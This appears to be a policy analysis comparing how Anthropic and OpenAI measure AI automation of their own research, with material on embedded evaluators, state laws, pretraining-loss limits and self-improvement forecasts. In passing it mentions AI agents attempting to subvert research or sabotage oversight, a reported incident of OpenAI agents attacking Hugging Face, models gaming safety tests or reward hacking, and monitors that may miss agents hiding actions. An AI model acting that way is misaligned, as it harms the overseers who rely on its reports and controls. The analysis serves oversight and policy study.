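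The measurements could help show how labs used the time gained from a slowdown. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. With current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If labs slowed down for that purpose, safety's share of research compute should rise above 6%, or at least the total compute used for safety should increase. A lab that slowed its releases while both stayed flat would need to explain how it used the extra time.

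In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legal speed limit would require much more precise measurement than a voluntary snapshot provides, because a company could face penalties for slightly exceeding it.

### Fourteen metrics proposed in March

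*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for the extent of automation and its effects, six months before Anthropic published its own, shorter list. Joe Kwon, one of the paper's co-authors, also co-wrote the Epoch AI article from which Anthropic took its six levels.

They were particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap even while it improves oversight. If new tools let people check twice as much work, but agents produce four times as much, the share that people check falls by half.

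The table compares the 14 metrics with Anthropic's three measurements.

| Metric proposed in March | In Anthropic's three? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of AI R&D | No |
| 2. AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | No |
| 3. Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight systems catch in trials | No |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or sabotage | No |
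| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | No |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | No |
| 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | No |
| 8. How researchers divide their time | No |
| 9. Share of AI's output with defects, by level of oversight | No |
| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Partly, through the count of blocked actions |
| 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | No |
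| 12. How compute is divided | Partly, through the safety share |
| 13. Compute as a share of R&D spending | No |
| 14. Actions that AI may take without human approval | No |

Anthropic's index measures how much AI does in practice. No item on the list matches it exactly, but the March paper would assess the same thing through staff surveys and records of researchers' time. Anthropic has also released some of the missing items elsewhere, including benchmark scores and the results of its March staff survey, so a "No" doesn't mean the company keeps the information secret.

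Of the missing metrics, the ninth would help most in interpreting the 26% figure. Suppose 2% of AI-written changes were faulty when a person had directed the work closely, and 6% when a person had only approved the result. That would suggest that moving from AL3 to AL4 lowers quality, unless the jobs at AL4 were simply harder. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, because someone has to tag the work and trace faults back to it.

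The fourteenth, a list of what agents may do without approval, would take much less work and would help show whether company rules or the limits of Claude's ability kept all of Anthropic's work below AL5.

The paper also divides the work between organisations. Companies would track whether AI is automating capability research faster than safety research, and how automation affects oversight. Independent groups would estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and build surveys and time-tracking tools. Governments would set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Two of these metrics are subversion incidents and the division of compute, so Anthropic has published a rough version of figures that the paper suggested giving to governments in confidence.

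### Evidence or conclusions

Anthropic doesn't propose to publish everything that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Under the plan in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had criticised this kind of arrangement three weeks earlier in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. A model may also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game the test.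 Researchers can't develop better standards if they have to rely on judgements without seeing the evidence and reasoning behind them.

This criticism applies more to some of Anthropic's measurements than to others. Dividing up compute is fairly close to accounting, so an evaluator with access to the logs could confirm the 6% once everyone agreed on the categories. Deciding whether a monitor would catch an agent trying to hide something is an open research problem. An evaluator's private assurance is worth less on that question, because another expert with the same evidence might disagree. METR's autumn assessment had this difficulty, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

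### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them work in its offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can't veto them, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

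Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, meaning they can't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Full operational independence will be hard to achieve, because an evaluator with access like an employee's works on the company's computers and keeps that access only while the company allows it.

Evaluators working inside a lab can catch problems that tests of a finished model would miss. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model, and an outsider who receives only the model can't examine those procedures.

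OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The published terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It has the right to publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

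Safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

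The scope of each agreement determines which published figures an evaluator could check. If OpenAI announced that AI led 40% of its research, neither Apollo's topic nor Transluce's would cover that claim. METR's staff at Anthropic could in principle re-rate a sample of the index, plant test cases for the monitors and examine the compute logs. Six people could not do all of this every month while also assessing risk, so Anthropic and METR would have to decide which figures to check and how often. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A test that METR could repeat at OpenAI would be especially valuable because it would allow a fair comparison between the two companies.

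### What state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

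Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws requires a company to publish how much of its research AI does, how often its monitors block agents, or how it divides its compute. The closest provision is in SB 53, which requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries don't have to include a figure like the 26%.

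The laws could still bring such figures under scrutiny indirectly. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, and Anthropic's framework includes a threshold that is met when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. An auditor checking whether Anthropic follows its framework therefore has to ask how it measures that acceleration. A company could avoid this check by leaving such thresholds out of its framework, so this route penalises the labs that make the most commitments.

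Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than these. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers also publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Neither requirement would by itself produce standard numbers that people could compare between labs.

### Who chooses the yardsticks

Anthropic chose what to measure, designed the methods, collected the data and decided what to release. On the day the figures came out, Dave Karpf objected to the company having this much influence, although he was criticizing Amodei's essay, not the figures. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reportedly put its potential market at $30 trillion.

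The figures are also good publicity. The 26% suggests that Claude can do the work of highly paid engineers, and the low block rate suggests that it can do so safely, both of which would appeal to investors. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the companies stood to gain from warning people about their own products while seeking to shape the rules.

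A commercial motive doesn't make a number wrong, and openness has also brought Anthropic awkward press coverage. After it gave METR access, another Associated Press story on ABC News ran under a headline contrasting the company's rapid acceleration with its chief executive's calls to slow down. A company interested only in publicity would probably not have taken that risk just before a share sale.

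Selective reporting is a more serious worry than false figures. Chan and colleagues warn that companies will tend to share strong results and that weak ones may go unreported. For example, a company might publish the detection rate of its oversight systems only when it looks good. Anthropic's September figures include a block rate, which is hard to interpret whether it is high or low, but no detection rate. Anthropic may not have published one because realistic tests of this kind take a lot of work, but readers can't tell whether that is the reason.

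A public body could choose the measurements instead. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, and have it measure recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented that the framework's obligations form a sequence, but that it doesn't state the early steps. For example, an office can't measure self-improvement at five labs until it has staff who know how and the right to see the data. Until then, officials have only the figures that companies volunteer, which they can criticise and improve.

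### Trade secrets and competition law

Publishing some measurements would help competitors. If a lab revealed that it now needed a third of last year's compute to reach the same performance, rivals would learn that a large improvement was possible and might guess where to look. They would learn much less from a percentage like Anthropic's 6%, which reveals neither the total nor what the projects were.

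Industry-wide figures protect companies further, but they can hide which lab most needs attention. If three equally large labs spent 2%, 6% and 10% of their research compute on safety, the published average would be 6%. It would still be 6% if the first lab cut its share to zero and the third raised its share to 12%. The public would not see the first lab's cut, but a government that collected each lab's figures in confidence could act on it.

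Competition law is a problem mainly for steps that might follow measurement. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve AI more slowly could look like that. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic could start by publishing its own figures, since it doesn't need its rivals' consent to do so. The legal risk would grow if labs began to exchange detailed, current data privately, because each could use the data to check whether the others were slowing down. Reporting to a government office, or publishing figures some months late, would reduce that risk.

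### When a measurement becomes a target

A measurement often becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic currently faces no penalty based on its figures. If a law capped the share of work that AI leads at 30%, a lab could have agents stop halfway through each job and ask a person to choose the next step. Much of the work would then count as AL3 instead of AL4, even if the person always picked the agent's first suggestion.

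The oversight figure could create bad incentives, since rewarding a low block rate would encourage a lab to loosen its monitor and rewarding a high one would encourage it to block harmless actions.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together, because each has different weaknesses. In the first example, records of how researchers spend their time would show that the new approvals took only seconds each. The share of faulty work would also stay the same, even though closer direction should have reduced it. A determined lab could distort those figures too, but it would have to keep them consistent with one another, and evaluators in the building could ask its engineers how they spent their time.

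## OpenAI's figures and the proposal to measure prediction loss

OpenAI published figures on its own use of AI 11 days before Anthropic did. It checked how often agents finished the tasks that researchers gave them, while Anthropic rated how much of its work Claude led. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a lab's models predict text, which doesn't depend on who does the work.

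### How OpenAI counts completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) used records of coding agents' work in the company's research organisation. OpenAI counted everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. These people chose which tasks to give the agents, so the tasks were not a random sample of the company's research.

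An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It also counted how often a person had to steer the agent. A brief hint and a complete change of plan might each count as one intervention.

Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. For example, if agents had succeeded at 60% of tasks that long, they would have completed fewer than 30% of them without intervention.

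OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is probably easier because a failing run often shows clear signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct and fast on many chips.

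Because the spread is so wide, the overall rate depends on which tasks people delegate. If a lab delegated only those two types of work and monitoring went from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate would rise from 41% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, since some three-hour tasks are much harder than others.

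Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also skew the success rate. If 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents completed 46% of the other 70 unaided, the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Time estimates that ran high would also raise the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, because easy one-hour tasks would be counted among them.

Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't rely on an AI judge. Researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal technical-support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel where the questions had gone instead. One team had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August,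 and $2,400 according to the November post. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day. These figures measure how much AI the staff used, and are weak evidence of how much useful research came out of it.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which accompanied the scale that Anthropic adapted. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the output. This fits the view that people still choose the direction of research, but the measure understates planning, because a decision can take one sentence while a program can take thousands of lines.

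### One task under both measures

OpenAI's 46% being higher than Anthropic's 26% doesn't mean that OpenAI has automated more of its research. Suppose, for example, that a researcher notices that a model scores lower on a test than it did last week and wants to know why. Finding out would take a person about three hours.

| What happens | OpenAI's unaided success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks | Anthropic's level, if the whole category of work went this way |
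|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the cause alone and the researcher approves its fix | Success | AL4 |
| The agent finds the cause after one hint | Not an unaided success | Probably AL4 |
| The agent blames the wrong thing and the researcher believes it | Failure, if the classifier notices | AL4 |
| The researcher splits the job into three one-hour requests, and the agent completes each | Three successes, but among shorter tasks | AL3 |
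| The researcher does the job without AI | Not counted | AL0 |

The bottom row affects the totals most. Suppose two labs each have 100 equal tasks. Lab A delegates ten to agents, which finish nine without help. Its unaided success rate is 90%, but AI leads at most 10% of its work. Lab B delegates 60, and agents finish 27 alone and need a hint or two on the other 33. Its unaided success rate is 45%, but AI may lead 60% of its work.

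The two companies could fix this fairly easily. OpenAI already sorts agent output by Epoch AI's tasks, so it could also rate how much of each task AI does, including tasks nobody delegated. Anthropic could take the work it rates AL4 and report how often Claude got it right without a correction.

### What pretraining loss measures

In pretraining, a model estimates how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens, then

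$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given equal probability to four possible tokens each time. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

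A good predictor can also compress text. A token takes one bit to store if the model gives it a probability of 1/2, two bits if 1/4 and three bits if 1/8. The weaker model therefore needs six bits for the passage and the better one needs three. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large body of data, and that progress in compression is therefore the key thing to track.

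Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November, made public OpenAI's loss figures on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model.

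Loss did not fall steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from later stages of training. This supports nostalgebraist's explanation of why OpenAI's benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Since GPT-5.3, loss has fallen quickly again.

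The recent drop may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Toby Ord's concern that OpenAI's way of measuring loss produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its test set of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for that.

### Pachocki's common limits

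In September, Pachocki had already called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The November essay suggested how a slowdown might work. Labs would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow the first. They would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

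The essay treats the matter as urgent because Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be and says that labs may not be testing for them. Over the same period, Pachocki also expects current methods of checking whether models are aligned to get worse, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

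A lab that finds a more efficient way to train can build a stronger model on the same number of chips. A limit on loss would account for this gain if it came in pretraining, whereas a limit on compute would not. Loss also doesn't depend on how much of the research AI did, so nobody has to decide whether Claude "led" a task before applying the limit.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea of agreed limits on 30 November, with safeguards required before each step up. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) noted that their essay named no outside body to check compliance.

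Pachocki named four problems with the proposal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists them: labs are hard to compare, the loss is far removed from tests that anyone can act on, it does not measure progress after pretraining, and its floor is unknown. The floor is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since no model can always guess what a programmer will name a variable. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover more than half of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.65, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. Larsen and his co-authors are not very worried about the floor or the distance from practical tests, because both affect when to slow down and they think the slowdown should happen now.

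### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it as a limit.

The first objection is that loss doesn't register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, AECI, the index METR used in its assessment. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news item, gives these figures:

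| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's pace before October 2025, which was roughly 15 points a year. A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

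The same table contains some evidence in favour of using loss as a measure. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the heavy reinforcement learning used for the reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. Two models are a small sample, but this is the result one would expect if loss tracks ability fairly well among models with similar later training.

Kaplan also objects that labs could game the limit. A lab could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, and the change would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Larsen and his co-authors give the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on text with a Z is infinite.

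A lab could also use a subtler version, training a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a common token, one in every 100 tokens, a probability of one in a million. That token alone would contribute 0.14 to the average loss, raising it to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. The model would lose very little ability, and a short round of further training might restore the token's normal probability. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities. This would be harder if the lab had a plausible research reason for an unusual method.

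Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A badly designed training task can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's September data show how readily a lab can shift its compute. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. In the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, compute for Astra-class models then fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the lost compute. This shift was between models, not from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but it makes Kaplan's prediction more believable.

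Larsen and his co-authors accept much of this criticism but still favour the proposal. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need other limits as well. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended or someone broke it. They would limit research into those methods too. They would rather have an imperfect standard that people can amend than no standard, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

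Kaplan wants labs to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raised the use of evaluators inside the labs. The four measures together are more complete than loss alone, but two of them are much harder to measure than loss. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR was still substantially uncertain how much AI had sped up research, and nobody could enforce a limit on a quantity that uncertain.

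### Comparing one lab's loss with another's

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so their figures aren't on the same scale. One company's code may be more repetitive and easier to predict.

Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. That gap, which comes only from the difference in tokens, is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's model at 0.76.

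According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Comparing slopes still needs some care, because if both models in the example cut their total loss by 10, the loss per token would fall by 0.10 for one and 0.08 for the other. The percentage fall would be the same, so percentages are safer to compare, though they wouldn't remove the differences between the two codebases.

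Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the token problem. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set to address the other problems. The test set would have to stay secret, because a model that had seen the text in training would predict it too well.

Google DeepMind appears not to have published comparable figures for loss or for the share of research that AI does. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other frontier labs to release their loss curves, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. Anthropic released its loss curves on 4 December.

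### What would move each figure

The measures respond to different changes, so they can give different results without any of them being wrong. The table lists four changes that could happen at a lab, each considered separately.

| Change | Share of work AI leads | Agents' unaided success | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stop approving every step, with the same model | Rises | May rise | Same | Same |
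| Reinforcement learning makes a model better at long tasks | Rises once staff rely on it | Rises | Same | Rises |
| A stronger model finishes pretraining, but nobody uses it yet | Same | Same | Falls | Same until the lab tests the finished model |
| Staff delegate harder tasks | May rise | Falls | Same | Same |

Loss would give the earliest warning of a much stronger model, because a lab can measure it before the model does any work. But it would have given almost no sign of the advance that came with reasoning models, which changed what AI could do in research while loss barely moved. The success rate and the share of work AI leads would both reflect such a change, but only after researchers started using the new models.

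Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that how much of the development work AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as measures of model performance. Unlike a loss curve, Anthropic's September figures cover both.

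## What the figures mean for forecasts of self-improving AI

In a November post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and got "Claude leading internal research by mid-2027", with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anyone can repeat the extrapolation with two readings, 26% for August 2026 and 1% for February, rounding up Anthropic's figure of "under 1%".

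### Three curves through two points

A straight line through the two readings rises about 4.2 percentage points a month, reaching 50% in about February 2027 and 90% in late 2027. Todd's dates are fairly close to this line, which is at about 70% in mid-2027 and 93% in December.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, is steepest at 50% and flattens out as it nears 100%. On this curve, the odds grow by the same factor every month. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work were 1 to 99 in February and 26 to 74 in August, about 35 times higher, which works out at a factor of 1.8 a month. With *t* as the number of months after August, the two formulas are

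$$\text{line} = 26 + 4.17\,t \qquad\qquad \text{logistic curve} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{\,1.05 - 0.59\,t}}$$

The logistic curve reaches 50% in about October 2026 and 90% in about February 2027. The same two readings therefore give dates for 90% that are ten months apart.

Two readings aren't enough to tell which curve is right. Each formula has two adjustable numbers, a level and a rate, so each can pass exactly through both points. A third curve fits just as well, but the share of work Claude leads levels off at 60% and never reaches 90%. This could happen if people keep the rest for themselves or Claude can't do it. The table compares all three curves.

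| Month | Straight line | Logistic curve | Logistic curve that levels off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| November 2026 | 39% | 67% | 50% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% | 58% |
| August 2027 | 76% | Over 99% | 60% |

Anthropic appears not to have published a later reading. A November figure would be a good test because the three curves are at least 11 points apart by then, a difference that a modest bias in the judge model's ratings probably wouldn't hide. Spring readings would help less. A May figure could count against the straight line, but it couldn't separate the two S-shaped curves, which diverge only after August.

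The logistic curve is also sensitive to the exact value reported as "under 1%". If Claude led one of the 378 categories in February and all categories counted equally, the starting figure was 0.26%. The curve then reaches 90% in December 2026 instead of February 2027, while the straight line hardly changes.

All of these dates are based on Anthropic carrying on as before, but the company expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate a slowdown. The dates also apply only to the work in the July 2026 basket, not to new jobs that people take on later.

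### AL5 has no trend to extend

At AL4 a person still supervises the work, so a high share at that level is not full automation. The share at AL5, the fully autonomous level, was still zero in August. A straight line through zeros stays at zero, and a logistic curve can't start from zero because multiplying odds of zero by 1.8 every month still gives zero.

The zero share at AL5 is weak evidence that full autonomy is far away. In February the share at AL4 was also nearly zero, which left almost no trend to extrapolate, but six months later it was 26%. The AL5 share could rise just as suddenly if many kinds of work are close to that level, or stay at zero for years if Anthropic keeps requiring a person's approval.

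### Cotra's milestones for automation

Even if all of Anthropic's work reached AL4, the company would not have recursive self-improvement, because people would still decide which model to build and whether each piece of it was good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, suggests judging how much people still matter by asking what would happen to progress if they all left. The answer gives three milestones:

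- **Adequacy:** AI can make at least some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** progress would speed up without people, as in chess, where a human partner only costs a strong program time.

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by more than 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because a tractor doesn't plant a field by itself. Machines can therefore contribute a lot without being able to work alone.

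Suppose an AI lab makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, and would make 20 with people alone. If its agents would stop once people stopped giving them requests, they would make no progress without people and would fall short of adequacy. If they could choose their own tasks, even poorly, and make five units without people, they would be adequate. At 30 units they would be past parity, and at 101 they would have reached supremacy. The index could show 100% at AL4 in all four cases, as long as staff were still assigning and approving the work.

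Cotra's definition of "full automation of AI R&D" falls between parity and supremacy. It is met if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. In the example, that means more than 75 units without people.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents left to themselves would get "catastrophically stuck" and research would stop within weeks. Cotra was not certain, because agents could already run for a long time and give instructions to other agents. Nobody is likely to notice the moment AI reaches adequacy, since no lab would hand its research to agents that could barely manage it.

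The other three milestones apply the same tests to AI production, which is everything needed to make and run AI, including chips, chip factories and power plants. A lab could reach supremacy in research and still depend on people to build its next data centre.

### Forecasts and their reasons

The published forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. In May 2026, an Anthropic co-founder put the chance of self-improving AI by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a Hindi news report from October, gives Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's view that AI could be improving itself by 2027. These forecasts are compatible because "could" doesn't specify a probability.

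Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, goes further and considers it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", a period when AI drives change too fast for people to predict. Clark's main reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. This is good evidence that AI can do research, but less direct evidence that a lab could leave AI to build the next model, because that involves many jobs besides making discoveries.

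OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target, so it doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks success is. An automated researcher could also be far from able to run a whole lab.

Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The main reasons were that METR estimated a twofold acceleration, that it found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that both findings matched what the labs had been saying. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. Outsiders can't check the second reason, which matters most for a long extrapolation, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

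The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI would reach this milestone roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, it is closer to Cotra's parity than to supremacy. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

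They used several methods, some of which give a range of dates.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that lab staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
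| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. The full model takes METR's estimate as an input, and the taste method relies on the same recent burst of progress. If that burst came mostly from better training methods and not from AI doing research, as nostalgebraist suspects, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason. The automation levels are more independent, but they don't measure whether a company could do without its researchers. Anyone who extends them has to assume what share of work at AL4 or AL5 would be enough for that.

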